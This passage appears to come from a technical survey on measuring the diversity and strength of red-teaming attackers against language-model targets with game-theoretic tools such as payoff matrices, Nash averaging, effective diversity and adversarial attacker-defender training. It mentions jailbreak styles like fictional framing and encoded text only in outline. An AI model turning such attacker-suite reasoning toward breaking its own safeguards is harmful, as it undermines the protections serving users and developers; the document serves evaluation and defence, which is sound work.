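Different attacks can also produce the same results. Suppose one attacker uses fictional framing, another uses encoded text, and each breaks both targets in 50% of tries. Their profiles are identical even though they exploit different weaknesses. A tester who drops the second attacker as a duplicate will find and repair only the weakness to fictional framing, and the repaired targets will look safe while remaining vulnerable to encoded text.

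Balduzzi and colleagues' definitions explain how this can happen. Two agents are *behaviorally identical* if they get the same results against every possible opponent, but only *empirically indistinguishable* if they get the same results against the opponents tested. A payoff matrix can only establish the latter. (Despite the name, "behaviorally identical" refers to results, so it is closer to what Liu and colleagues call response diversity.)

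A tester can often separate such attackers by adding a column for a repaired version of a target. In the four-attacker example, C may be the only attacker that still breaks target 1 after the developer fixes the weakness that A exploits. If so, the new column raises the rank of the matrix from 2 to 3, and C is no longer redundant, even with the imaginary attacker that never succeeds.

Recording more than success or failure can also help distinguish attackers. Balduzzi and colleagues note that researchers could report how agents play a game as well as who wins. A red team could similarly give each consequence its own column, counting data leaks separately from file deletions. Attackers that break the same target with different consequences would then have different profiles. Two attackers could still cause the same consequence through different flaws, so testers should compare techniques before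 removing an attacker that looks like a duplicate.

### Choosing the targets

The choice of targets can change which attackers look strong as well as which look different. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that someone who sees only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better. Rock's value shows only when scissors is included. Similarly, an attacker that looks useless in a test may be the only one that can break a target the testers left out.

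Testing on several near-identical versions of a model adds little information but can change the scores. If each target in the four-attacker example appears twice, the expected cardinality of A and B rises from 0.53 to 0.80, though the attackers are the same. Dividing L by the number of targets or normalizing the rows removes this effect when every target appears equally often, but not when only some of them have copies.

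The most informative targets for measuring diversity are those that some attackers break and others do not. If no attacker breaks a target, its column is all zeros and has no effect on the scores. A target that every attacker always breaks makes their profiles look more alike. For example, adding one to the profiles of A and B lowers their Vendi score from 2 to 1.49.

If a tester picks targets because some attackers break them and others don't, the suite will look more diverse than it is against the models people actually use. A target that every attacker breaks may not help to compare them, but it needs repair the most. It is better to choose the targets before seeing the results and to include the systems the developer plans to release.

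### Noise in the success rates

Testers can only estimate each entry in the matrix from a limited number of tries. If an attacker's true success rate is 80%, an estimate from 25 independent tries has a standard error of 8 percentage points. The difference between the estimates for two identical attackers then has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so their profiles will usually look slightly different. With 400 tries, the standard error falls to 2 points. Repeating one text 400 times would give a precise rate for that text, but not for an attacker that writes a new text each time.

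Sampling noise almost always makes a suite look more diverse by these measures. Suppose ten identical attackers each have a 50% chance per try of breaking each of ten targets. The true rank is 1 and the true expected cardinality is 0.96. If a tester estimates each success rate from 25 tries, the measured rank will almost certainly be 10, and the expected cardinality will average about 1.6.

To check for this, the tester can run each attacker twice and compare its two profiles. Two attackers should count as different only if their profiles clearly differ more than two runs of the same attacker do. The tester can also simulate many matrices in which all the attackers have the same true rates, and compute the diversity score for each to see how high it gets by chance.

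More tries do not correct errors made by the judge. If the judge often misreads one target's way of refusing, for example, it can create differences between targets that persist with more tries. Wallace and colleagues say that mislabeled results, ambiguous cases and errors in the reward affect their evaluations to some extent. When they replayed a set of human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, the only recorded success was a grading mistake. A single mistake like this matters little for an average success rate, but it could make an attacker look like the only one able to break a robust target, so testers should check such successes by hand.

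### The cost of filling the matrix

The total number of attempts is the number of attackers times targets times tries per pair. Testing 20 attackers on 10 targets takes 5,000 attempts with 25 tries per pair and 80,000 with 400. A new attacker adds only one row of results, but each new target has to be tested against every existing attacker. Attackers that adapt take even more compute, because they may query the target many times before submitting one attack.

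When agents play one another, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents. Balduzzi and colleagues say that evaluating every pair takes a lot of computation for large populations, but they leave it out when comparing the computation used in training because their own populations were small. Perez Nieves and colleagues used an existing matrix of results for 888 agents from AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, which covers nearly 394,000 pairs. Their method reached the lowest exploitability of the methods they tested while using fewer than 50 of the 888 agents, so a small selection can be enough for some purposes. But they already had the matrix when they made the selection, so this does not show that a tester could find such a group without first running most of the matches.

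Testers can save money by starting with a few tries per attacker-target pair and running more only where the results are uncertain or where two attackers look alike. They could also estimate missing entries in the matrix from the others, which works if the matrix has low rank. This is risky for red teaming because the estimates assume that untested pairs follow the same patterns as tested ones, and an attacker with an unusual strength would break those patterns.

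## Effective diversity and other measures built on a Nash equilibrium

An attacker can raise many diversity scores just by failing in an unusual way. Attacker C did this when it enlarged the gamescape (the set of results that mixtures of attackers can get). Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pick Your Battles* that there are "far more ways of acting incompetently" than of acting effectively. A search that rewards only difference may therefore collect mostly weak agents.

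One remedy is to count only the differences among strong agents. Measures built on a Nash equilibrium count an agent as strong if it has positive weight in the equilibrium, a definition that still works when agents beat one another in cycles. Researchers developed these measures for agents that play games against one another, so applying them to attackers and targets takes an extra step.

### Transitive and cyclic parts

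In a *symmetric* zero-sum game, both players choose from the same agents. Let A_ij be agent i's result against agent j, measured here as its win rate minus its loss rate. A certain win is 1, an even match is 0, and A_ji is always −A_ij. Balduzzi and colleagues proved in 2019 that every such game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. For a table of n agents,

$$A_{ij}=(r_i-r_j)+C_{ij},\qquad r_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j A_{ij},\qquad \sum_j C_{ij}=0$$

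Here r_i is agent i's rating, its average result over the whole population. The difference in ratings is the transitive part. In the cyclic part, C, every agent's wins and losses cancel out.

Suppose X beats Y by 0.5, Y beats Z by 0.5, and Z beats X by 0.2. The ratings are 0.1 for X, 0 for Y and −0.1 for Z. From the ratings alone, X should beat Y by 0.1, Y should beat Z by 0.1, and X should beat Z by 0.2. Subtracting these margins from the actual ones leaves a pure cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by 0.4.

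Cycles also occur among real systems. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of three Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second version beat a program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings, which give each player a single score, predicted the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings.

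The split depends on which agents are in the population. Rock, paper and scissors all have a rating of 0, but adding a second scissors raises rock's rating to 0.25 and lowers paper's to −0.25. A clone can therefore make a purely cyclic game look partly transitive.

### Effective diversity

*Effective diversity* measures how much the agents in a population's equilibrium beat one another. If p is the list of equilibrium weights,

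$$d=p^{\top}\lfloor A\rfloor_+\,p=\sum_{i,j}\lfloor A_{ij}\rfloor_+\,p_i\,p_j$$

where ⌊A⌋₊ is the payoff matrix with its negative entries set to 0. To interpret the formula, imagine drawing two agents at random according to their equilibrium weights. Effective diversity is the average margin by which the first beats the second, with losses counted as 0.

In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy has a weight of 1/3. There are three winning pairs, and each contributes 1 × 1/3 × 1/3, so the total is 1/3.

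| Population | Equilibrium weights | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | 1/3 |
| The same with a second scissors | 1/3 for rock, 1/3 for paper, 1/6 for each scissors | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper, scissors and an agent that beats all three | 1 for the new agent | 0 |
| X, Y and Z | 5/12 for X, 1/6 for Y, 5/12 for Z | 0.10 |

The second scissors changes nothing because the two copies split the weight of one. Expected cardinality, by contrast, rises when a strategy in this game is cloned. In the third population, the new agent has all the weight and can only tie with itself, so the score is 0. An agent can have a high weight and a low rating. In the last row, Z has the lowest rating of its group but as much weight as X, because it is the only agent that beats X.

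The score also depends on the size of the wins and the units of the payoff. If rock, paper and scissors each won only 55% of their favorable matches, the payoffs would be 0.1 and the effective diversity would be 0.033. Defining the payoff as the win probability minus 1/2, one option Balduzzi and colleagues suggest, would halve every score in the table.

With payoffs between −1 and 1, effective diversity is always below 1/2. In a balanced game where each of n strategies beats half of the others and loses to the rest, it equals (1 − 1/n)/2. This is 0.33 for three strategies, 0.40 for five and 0.495 for 101. It therefore becomes less sensitive as the number of strategies grows, just as the average distance between texts does.

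A more serious limitation for red teaming is that effective diversity is above 0 only when the game has cycles. In a transitive game, the equilibrium gives weight only to the agents with the highest score. These agents tie, so the effective diversity is 0. Suppose three testing agents find 10, 8 and 5 failure modes, with no overlap, and the payoff is the difference between two agents' counts. This game is transitive, so its effective diversity is 0, even though the two weaker agents found 13 failure modes that the strongest missed.

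Perez Nieves and colleagues similarly object to counting only winners, arguing that a weak agent may be good at a narrow task or may be a stepping stone to a stronger agent later in training. Both reasons apply to red teaming, where a weak attacker may reveal an unusual flaw that a better attacker could exploit more often.

### Nash averaging

*Nash averaging* uses an equilibrium to rate individual agents. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed it in 2018 because an ordinary average depends on which tasks a benchmark includes. In their example, three agents take three tasks, and the benchmark's makers then add a slight variant of the third task.

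| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Variant of task 3 | Average without variant | Average with variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86.0 | 83.8 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84.0 | 87.5 |

(These agents are unrelated to the four attackers.) Adding the variant reverses the ranking, although it tests almost nothing new. Nash averaging avoids this in three steps:

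1. Treat the table as a zero-sum game in which one player picks an agent to get a high score and the other picks a task to keep the score low.
2. Find the equilibrium. If there are several, use the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
3. Rate each agent by its average score over the tasks, using the tasks' equilibrium weights.

Here the equilibrium gives about 70% of the weight to task 1 and 30% to task 3. The Nash averages are 85.06 for A and C and 85.00 for B, with or without the variant.

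This makes it safe to include every available task without first removing near-duplicates. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) considers this important for language models, which must respond to many kinds of prompts. It also notes that Nash averaging is a rediscovery of maximal lotteries, an older method from voting theory, extended to arbitrary zero-sum payoffs.

In the same example, task 2 has no weight, so A's score on it could rise from 93 to 100 without changing any of the ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) criticizes Nash averaging because it may rate agents on only a few tasks when much more data is available. The paper also objects that a method that ignores copies of tasks leaves no way to give important tasks more weight.

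In a 2018 paper, Balduzzi and colleagues also applied Nash averaging to published scores for 20 agents on 54 Atari games, with humans included as an agent. Humans tied for first place, which they took as a sign that the benchmark had too many games that suited the programs. The tie is weak evidence that humans and the best programs were equally good, because all agents with positive equilibrium weight must have the same Nash average. If one had a higher average, the player choosing agents would do better by using only that one.

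### The equilibrium of the four-attacker example

In the four-attacker example, the first player picks an attacker to get a high success rate, and the second picks a target to keep it low.

Let x be the total weight on A and its clone A′, with the rest on B. The success rate is 0.8x against target 1 and 0.4(1 − x) against target 2. The second player will pick whichever target has the lower rate, so the first player does best by making them equal:

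$$0.8x=0.4(1-x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\tfrac13,\qquad \text{value}=0.8\times\tfrac13=\tfrac{4}{15}\approx 26.7\%$$

The *value* is the success rate the first player can guarantee. The second player's equilibrium strategy also gives 1/3 to target 1 and 2/3 to target 2. Against that mixture, A, A′ and B each succeed in 26.7% of tries and C in 10%, so C has no weight in the first player's equilibrium strategy.

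| Attacker | Average ASR (share of tries) | Equilibrium weight | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1/6 | 26.7% |
| A′ | 40% | 1/6 | 26.7% |
| B | 20% | 2/3 | 26.7% |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10% |

Together, A and A′ guarantee 0%, despite having the highest average ASR. A and B guarantee 26.7%, and pairing C with any of the others guarantees 10%. The value of the game therefore identifies A and B as the best pair, which the average ASR does not.

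The weights are harder to use for choosing attackers. B has the largest weight because it succeeds less often on its target and needs more tries to compensate, so the weight does not show that B is the strongest attacker. Clones also split their weight. If A had nine clones, each of the ten would have a weight of 1/30, and a tester who dropped every attacker with a weight below 5% would lose all of them. Merging clones before applying the cut-off avoids this.

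A weight of zero is also a poor reason to discard an attacker. If the developer fixes the weakness that A exploits and C still succeeds in 10% of its tries against target 1, the new equilibrium gives C all the weight, even though C's own results have not changed.

The game assumes that the attacker must be chosen before the target is known. This suits a tester who wants one suite for many models. A real attacker who knows which model is the target could use A on target 1 and B on target 2, with success rates of 80% and 40%.

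Giving important targets more weight is also difficult. Entering target 2 in the table twice does not change the total weight for each kind of target. Doubling its payoffs, to show that its failures do twice the harm, shifts effort away from it. B's weight falls from 2/3 to 1/2 because each try now does more harm, so fewer are needed.

### Making attackers and targets symmetric

Effective diversity requires a symmetric game, but attackers and targets have different roles. Balduzzi and colleagues exclude games with separate roles from their 2019 analysis. Their earlier work on Nash averaging addresses this by having each player supply both an agent and a task. In red teaming, each player would supply one attacker and one target.

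If S(a, d) is the success rate of attacker a against defender d, the first player's payoff is

$$\phi\bigl((a,d),(a',d')\bigr)=S(a,d')-S(a',d)$$

Each player gains when its own attacker succeeds and loses when the other player's attacker does. Swapping the players reverses the sign of the payoff, so the game is symmetric and zero-sum. *Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar idea for poker and the board game Stratego, training one policy that can play either side.

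Now suppose that success depends only on an attacker score s minus a defender score h, so S(a, d) = s_a − h_d. The payoff becomes

$$\phi=(s_a-h_{d'})-(s_{a'}-h_d)=(s_a+h_d)-(s_{a'}+h_{d'})$$

This is a difference between two ratings, one for each player, so the game is transitive and its effective diversity is 0.

In the four-attacker example, A with target 2 beats A with target 1, which beats B with target 1, which beats B with target 2, which in turn beats A with target 2. This cycle gives the game a positive effective diversity of 0.14.

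The symmetric version separates specialists from attackers that differ only in strength. Three attackers score 0.22 if each always breaks a different one of three targets. The three sets of attacks from the earlier strength table, where each set also breaks every weaker target, score 0. Expected cardinality hardly distinguishes the two cases.

But the score falls as the number of specialists grows. With n attackers that each always break a different one of n targets, the score is (1/n)(1 − 1/n), which is 0.25 for two specialists and 0.09 for ten. With more targets, a randomly drawn attacker is less likely to meet the one it can break, so most matches end in a tie. A tester who used this score to compare suites would prefer the two specialists to the ten, although the ten expose more weaknesses. Comparing only suites tested on the same targets is safer, but even then a single attacker that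 always breaks every target would reduce the score to 0.

### Training agents with rectified Nash response

Researchers have also used effective diversity as a training goal. They start from *Nash response*, which finds the equilibrium of the current population, trains a new agent to beat that mixture, and adds it to the population. Once the population can reproduce the equilibrium of the whole game, no new agent can beat the mixture and the search stops, possibly before it has found many useful strategies. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of a game with an added move that always forces a tie. That move is an equilibrium by itself, but the rest of the game may still contain rich strategies and counter-strategies.

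They therefore proposed *rectified Nash response*, which trains each agent that has positive equilibrium weight only against the agents it already beats or ties, in proportion to those opponents' weights. Rock, for example, would practice against scissors and get better at beating it. Training agents against those they lose to makes the population narrower in their example, because rock would practice against paper and become more like scissors.

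"Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games" tested rectified Nash response on Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide 10 coins among three areas and the higher bid wins each area, and on a continuous variant called differentiable Lotto. It compared two populations by solving the game between them and taking its value. Rectified Nash response beat ordinary Nash response, training against an even mixture of the population, and self-play (training against the latest version of oneself) over a wide range of training budgets. In Lotto, it was also the only method that enlarged the gamescape at every step.

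The method can also miss a strategy that beats every other. Perez Nieves and colleagues illustrate this with a four-strategy game from McAleer and colleagues. The rows and columns are rock, paper, scissors and a fourth strategy that beats each of them by 2/5:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&1&-\tfrac25\\1&0&-1&-\tfrac25\\-1&1&0&-\tfrac25\\\tfrac25&\tfrac25&\tfrac25&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Starting from rock alone, the search proceeds as follows:

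1. The best response to rock is paper, which wins by 1, while the fourth strategy wins by only 2/5. The search adds paper.
2. Paper now has all the equilibrium weight, and the best response to it is scissors. The search adds scissors.
3. All three now have equal weight. Rock trains against an even mixture of rock and scissors, where the best response is rock itself, with an average payoff of 1/2. The fourth strategy would get 2/5. The same happens for paper and scissors, so the search adds nothing and stops.

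The population still loses to the fourth strategy by 2/5, whatever mixture it plays. Ordinary Nash response would have found that strategy, because it scores 2/5 against the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, while each of those three averages 0.

This counterexample follows Balduzzi and colleagues' description of the method, but their algorithm uses a slightly different formula, which scores a new agent against the whole equilibrium mixture and counts the agent's losses as 0. Under that formula, rock, paper and scissors each score 1/3 in the last step and the fourth strategy scores 2/5, so the search would find it. But neither version would find a fourth strategy that won by only 0.3.

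The example also shows a problem with maximizing effective diversity. Rock, paper and scissors score 1/3, and adding the fourth strategy lowers the score to 0, so a search that maximized only effective diversity would reject the one strategy that makes the population unbeatable.

Other tests suggest that the problem extends beyond this example. McAleer and colleagues found that rectified Nash response rarely reached an approximate equilibrium in random games and never became hard to exploit in Leduc poker, a small six-card game. Perez Nieves and colleagues tested it on Colonel Blotto with the same numbers of coins and areas as the earlier study. Agents trained with expected cardinality as part of the goal were consistently less exploitable than those trained with rectified Nash response. This does not contradict the earlier Blotto result, because that study did not include the newer method.

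Garnelo and colleagues trained populations of four StarCraft II agents and measured their diversity by which units they built. Diversity was 3% with rectified Nash response and 39% when all the agents trained against one another. The best agents from the two methods won 43% and 47% of matches, respectively, against a fixed set of test opponents. The researchers report that the rectified method collapsed onto a single agent and could not recover. This can happen because the method gives useful opponents only to agents with positive weight, so once one agent has all the weight, the others get little training that would lead them to new strategies.

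Balduzzi and colleagues also warn of the opposite failure, in which every agent has a trick that works against only one opponent. Rectified Nash response would then keep producing highly specialized agents. This could be useful in red teaming if each trick exposed a different flaw, but wasteful if they were all variations of the same trick.

### Several equilibria and small errors

Many games have more than one equilibrium, and effective diversity can depend on which one a tester uses. In the symmetric version of the four-attacker example, the equilibrium conditions fix how often a player uses each attacker and each defender, but not how the player pairs them. One equilibrium pairs A with target 1 in a third of games and B with target 2 in the rest. These two combinations tie, so the effective diversity is 0. Other pairings give scores of up to about 0.14 from the same data.

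Choosing the equilibrium with the greatest entropy gives a unique answer, but clones can then affect the weights again. Suppose the tester adds a third target that none of the four attackers can break. The second player will always pick it, the value of the game falls to 0, and every mixture of attackers is an equilibrium. The greatest-entropy choice gives each attacker a weight of 1/4, so A and its clone A′ together have half of the weight, whereas A would have only a third if A′ were removed.

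Balduzzi and colleagues present their method as invariant to clones. Their proof shows that dividing an agent's weight among its copies gives another equilibrium. This establishes invariance when the original equilibrium is unique, but otherwise the entropy rule may select a different equilibrium, because copying an agent raises the entropy of the equilibria that use it. Effective diversity can also change when a strategy is cloned. Rock-paper-scissors has an effective diversity of 1/3. Under the entropy rule, adding a strategy that ties with all the others lowers this to 3/16, and adding a clone of that strategy lowers it to 3/25.

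Small errors in the payoffs can also have large effects. If a judge errs once in 100 tries, so that C appears to break the third target 1% of the time, C's weight jumps from 1/4 to 1. Robust targets are common in red teaming, so a tester who uses Nash averaging should consider analyzing the targets that nothing has broken separately from the rest.

Errors in close matches cause similar jumps. In the X, Y and Z example, doubling the differences in rating makes X and Z tie. If Z is very slightly better in their match, the equilibrium splits nearly all the weight evenly between X and Z. If X is slightly better, X has all of it. Effective diversity falls smoothly to 0 here as the match becomes even, but it can jump in other games. In the counterexample, effective diversity would still be 0 if the fourth strategy beat the others by 0.01 instead of 2/5, but it would be 1/3 if that strategy lost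 to each of them by 0.01. These margins correspond to win rates of 50.5% and 49.5%, and distinguishing either from 50% by two standard errors takes about 40,000 matches per opponent.

The value of the game is much more stable than the mixture's weights. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, and if every payoff is wrong by at most 0.01, so is the value. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that in a symmetric game, no opponent can beat the equilibrium mixture computed from such payoffs by more than 0.01. A mixture found from slightly wrong data is therefore still nearly as good as the true one, even if its weights look completely different. Testers can rely on the value and the mixture's guaranteed success rate more than on the individual weights. To see how far the weights and the effective diversity can be trusted, they can resample the tries behind each success rate, solve the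 game again each time, and report the range of results.

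## When attacker and target are not exact opponents

The guarantees of equilibrium measures, such as a single value for the game, depend on one side's gain being exactly the other's loss. Open-ended testing often doesn't meet this condition. A defender that refused every request would be safe but useless, so developers also score defenders on useful work and penalize needless refusals. Some reward attackers for novelty, which doesn't lower the defender's score. Many evaluations also compare two models on the same prompt, so the game has three players instead of two.

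### Unequal rewards

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvGame, a method that trains an attacker and a defender together. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests without changing their meaning. The defender should answer the harmless requests and deflect the harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject.

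The simplest reward for the attacker would be the negative of the defender's. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, because it succeeds whenever the defender produces gibberish. They instead reward it for getting harmful requests answered and harmless ones deflected. Their judge compares pairs of responses, but simple scores for a harmful request show the difference:

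| Response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward if negated | Attacker's reward in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the attacker's reward is the negative of the target's, gibberish earns the attacker as much as a harmful answer. AdvGame rewards neither side for gibberish, so its game is no longer zero-sum.

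Extra rewards do not always matter this much. Suppose the attacker gains 1 point and the defender loses 1 for each successful attack, and the attacker also gets a bonus of 0.2 for trying a new technique. The defender cannot affect the bonus, so subtracting it from the defender's score would not change the defender's best choices. The subtraction would make the game zero-sum and leave its equilibria the same. The same reasoning applies to a usefulness score that depends only on the defender, such as its accuracy on a fixed set of ordinary tasks. It generally fails when an extra reward depends on both sides, as when the attacker gets the bonus only for new attacks that succeed.

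Dropping the zero-sum assumption can also remove a safety guarantee. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) proves that at a Nash equilibrium of its zero-sum game, the defender's expected reward is at least 0 for every prompt. A plain refusal earns 0, so if some prompt led to a lower reward, the attacker would use it and the defender would do better by refusing. But an attacker with other sources of reward might never use that prompt, and the defender would then gain nothing by improving its response.

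*MAGIC* (2026) points out that even the zero-sum guarantee covers only averages. For a prompt that the attacker never uses, the defender could give a response worth +1 half the time and one worth −1 the other half, and still satisfy the guarantee. *MAGIC* treats the game as sequential and proves a guarantee for every response the defender might give.

### Choosing a side of the road

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use driving to illustrate another problem. Suppose two drivers each choose left or right, and each gets 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they do not. The game has three Nash equilibria:

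| Equilibrium | Strategies each driver uses | Each driver's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both drive on the left | 1 | 1 |
| Both drive on the right | 1 | 1 |
| Each picks a side at random | 2 | 1/2 |

Measuring diversity by counting the strategies with positive weight could give either one or two for the same payoffs, depending on the equilibrium. The equilibrium with the higher count also has the worst outcome.

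In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can follow a different equilibrium, and the result is still an equilibrium with the same value. Driving is not zero-sum, so a driver following one equilibrium can crash into a driver following another.

Equilibria are also harder to compute. In a two-player zero-sum game, a computer can find one quickly by solving a *linear program*, which optimizes a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. In general games, even approximating a Nash equilibrium is computationally hard in the worst case.

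How testers record results can cause the same difficulty. In *Nash without Numbers*, Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026) define an equilibrium for players who can rank their options but cannot put numbers on them. This could suit red teams whose judges only compare responses. Each possible move by the opponent counts as a voter, weighted by its probability, and the player chooses the option that wins the vote. Gemp and colleagues show that under simple voting rules, such as giving points by rank, some plainly adversarial games become non-zero-sum and can no longer be solved by the fast method.

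Some non-zero-sum games have a unique equilibrium. In an idealized version of AdvGame, the defender sees each prompt before responding and can choose its response to each one separately. Its best response to a prompt therefore does not depend on how often the attacker uses that prompt. Penalties for moving far from the original models leave each side with exactly one best strategy. Real models cannot adjust each response separately, because training on one prompt also changes the responses to others.

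### Subtracting the average result

Garnelo and colleagues adapted effective diversity to games that are not zero-sum. They calculate u, the population's expected result against itself at equilibrium, and subtract it from every payoff before removing the negative entries:

$$d=p^{\top}\lfloor A-u\rfloor_+\,q$$

Here p and q are the two sides' equilibrium weights. In a symmetric zero-sum game, u is 0 and p can equal q, which gives the original measure. In other games, the score counts results better than the population's average. Adding the same constant to every payoff does not change the score.

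The score still depends on the choice of equilibrium. In the road game, it is 0 if both drivers always choose the left. If each picks a side at random, u is 1/2 and the score is 1/4, because half of the encounters are matches and each match is 1/2 above the average. Garnelo and colleagues describe results above the average as "exploits", but two drivers who choose the same side are not exploiting each other.

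The paper's appendix defines the equilibrium as the minimax solution of the payoff matrix, which a linear program can find. For the road game, this gives only the random equilibrium and a score of 1/4. But the method gets this single answer by assuming that the other driver wants to crash, which changes the game being solved.

The paper's own variant of rock-paper-scissors has the same feature, since two identical strategies each receive 0.5 when they meet. With equal weights on the three strategies, the average payoff u is 1/6 and the adjusted score is 0.39, compared with 1/3 for the ordinary game. Matches between identical strategies contribute 0.11 of the 0.39. The adjustment therefore corrects for a different average payoff but cannot distinguish a strategy beating its opponent from two strategies doing well together. The paper reports no experiment that tests the adjustment separately.

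The same formula can also apply directly to a table of attackers and targets, without first making the game symmetric. This avoids the earlier problem of deciding how each player pairs its attacker with a defender. In the four-attacker example, u is 4/15 and the score is 0.12. But the formula takes only one payoff table, so it cannot include a separate score for the defender's usefulness.

### Elo ratings and repeated prompts

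Public comparisons of language models often use Elo ratings. The difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If model X has a lead of R points over model Y, its predicted win rate is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-R/400}}$$

The rating reflects average performance over the prompts in the test. Suppose X always wins on coding prompts and Y always wins on writing prompts. With equal numbers of each, the models have the same rating. With three coding prompts for every writing prompt, X wins 75% of comparisons and leads by 191 points. If someone then submits each coding prompt three times, X wins 90% and leads by 382 points, although the copies add no information. Including several near-identical targets would skew a rating of attackers in the same way.

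Liu and colleagues simulated what happens when developers try to maximize such ratings. Each simulated model has a level of ability in each of several independent skills, and each prompt draws on those skills in its own proportions. A model's lead over another on a prompt is the difference in their abilities, weighted by those proportions. In each round, a new model accumulates random improvements until it ranks first.

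The prompts stay the same in one version of the simulation, while in the other each round also adds the best of 64 random prompts. Under Elo, the best prompt is the one that separates the models most on average. Under the alternative, which rates models and prompts at an equilibrium, the best prompt is the one with the highest rating.

The researchers used Shannon entropy to measure how evenly ability was spread over the skills. Over 32 trials, development guided by Elo steadily reduced this entropy, and the skills narrowed further when the prompts that best separated the models were added. Development guided by equilibrium ratings preserved the entropy.

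Improving at the most common skill raises a model's Elo rating the most. If the prompts average 50% coding, 30% writing and 20% mathematics, one extra unit of coding ability raises a model's average result by 0.5, while one of mathematics raises it by only 0.2, so every developer works on coding. At an equilibrium, the weight is instead on prompts that separate the strongest models. Once these models are all good at coding, other skills separate them better, and the weight moves to prompts that test those skills.

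The simulated developers care only about ratings, and their models' skills are completely independent, so the effect is probably weaker in practice. But it could also occur in red teaming, because a developer trying to raise an attacker's average success rate over a fixed set of targets has the most to gain by improving against the most common kind of target.

### Two models and a prompt

The equilibrium ratings in the simulation come from a game with three players. The *prompt player* chooses a prompt, while the *king* and the *rebel* each choose a model. A judge compares the two models' responses and gives the king's a score of −1, −1/2, 0, 1/2 or 1. The prompt player gets the size of the difference, whichever model is better:

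| Result | King | Rebel | Prompt player |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's model is much better | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rebel's model is slightly better | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two different models tie | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both players chose the same model | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The penalty in the last row discourages the rebel from copying the king. Without it, the two could become the same model, and the prompt player would have no reason to prefer one prompt over another.

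A model's rating is how much the king's expected payoff changes if the king switches to that model while the other players keep their equilibrium strategies. The best models have a rating of 0, and the others have negative ratings. A red team could use the same structure, with two attackers in place of the models and a target in place of the prompt.

Liu and colleagues applied the game to 17 models and 500 prompts from a public benchmark. A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of models eight times on each prompt, four times in each order, for a total of 544,000 judgments. Filling in such a table therefore takes many model calls before anyone can compute an equilibrium.

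This game has many equilibria, including 80 in which every player uses a single strategy. These come from five combinations of a prompt and a king's model, each with 16 possible choices for the rebel. The king's model is Gemini 1.5 Pro in two of the combinations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two and Gemini 1.5 Flash in one, so the apparent winner depends on the equilibrium. Another 128 computed equilibria with random mixtures each gave different ratings.

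They use the *limiting logit equilibrium* to choose among the equilibria. The calculation starts with players who choose completely at random and gradually makes them more responsive to their payoffs. In almost every game, this leads to a single equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues then checked how well each of the 128 equilibria would work if players were unsure which one the others would play. The equilibrium the researchers had selected gave the highest total expected payoff, so it was the least risky. This makes it a reasonable choice, although the game may have equilibria that their search did not find.

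### Affinity entropy

Choosing a unique equilibrium does not by itself make ratings clone-invariant. Liu and colleagues show this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head toward each other and each chooses to swerve or go straight. Both get 0 if both swerve and −12 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1.

In one equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 11/12. In the other two, one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight. The first has a total Shannon entropy of 0.57, compared with 0 for the others, so a rule that maximizes entropy selects it.

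If each driver gets a second copy of "straight", the driver who always goes straight can choose randomly between the copies. This raises the entropy of those equilibria to 0.693, while the first equilibrium's entropy rises only to 0.689. The rule therefore switches to an equilibrium in which one driver always swerves, although the copy adds nothing to the game.

The limiting logit equilibrium has a similar weakness because its path starts with equal weight on every listed strategy. If the list contains strategy A once and strategy B twice, the path starts with two-thirds of the weight on B and may end at a different equilibrium than if B were listed once.

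*Affinity entropy* corrects this by taking account of how similar the strategies are. If x is the list of weights,

$$H(x)=\frac{1}{p}\Bigl[1-\sum_i\bigl((Ux)_i\bigr)^{p+1}\Bigr]$$

U is a table of similarities between strategies, from 0 for unrelated strategies to 1 for clones. Each column is rescaled so that its entries, raised to the power p + 1, add up to 1. The constant p is between 0 and 1, and Liu and colleagues set it to 1.

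For A, B and B's clone B′, the formula with p = 1 becomes

$$H=1-x_A^2-(x_B+x_{B'})^2$$

This is the Simpson index with B and B′ counted as one category. It is greatest when A has half the weight and B and B′ share the other half in any proportion. The maximum is 1/2 with or without the clone. Starting the path from such a distribution therefore gives the same equilibrium in both cases.

To test the method, the researchers added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 copies, the model had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ratings even with 500. When the researchers replaced affinity entropy with Shannon entropy, the equilibrium ratings also changed. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, and the researchers warn that it may have favored its own responses, so its first place is weaker evidence of its quality.

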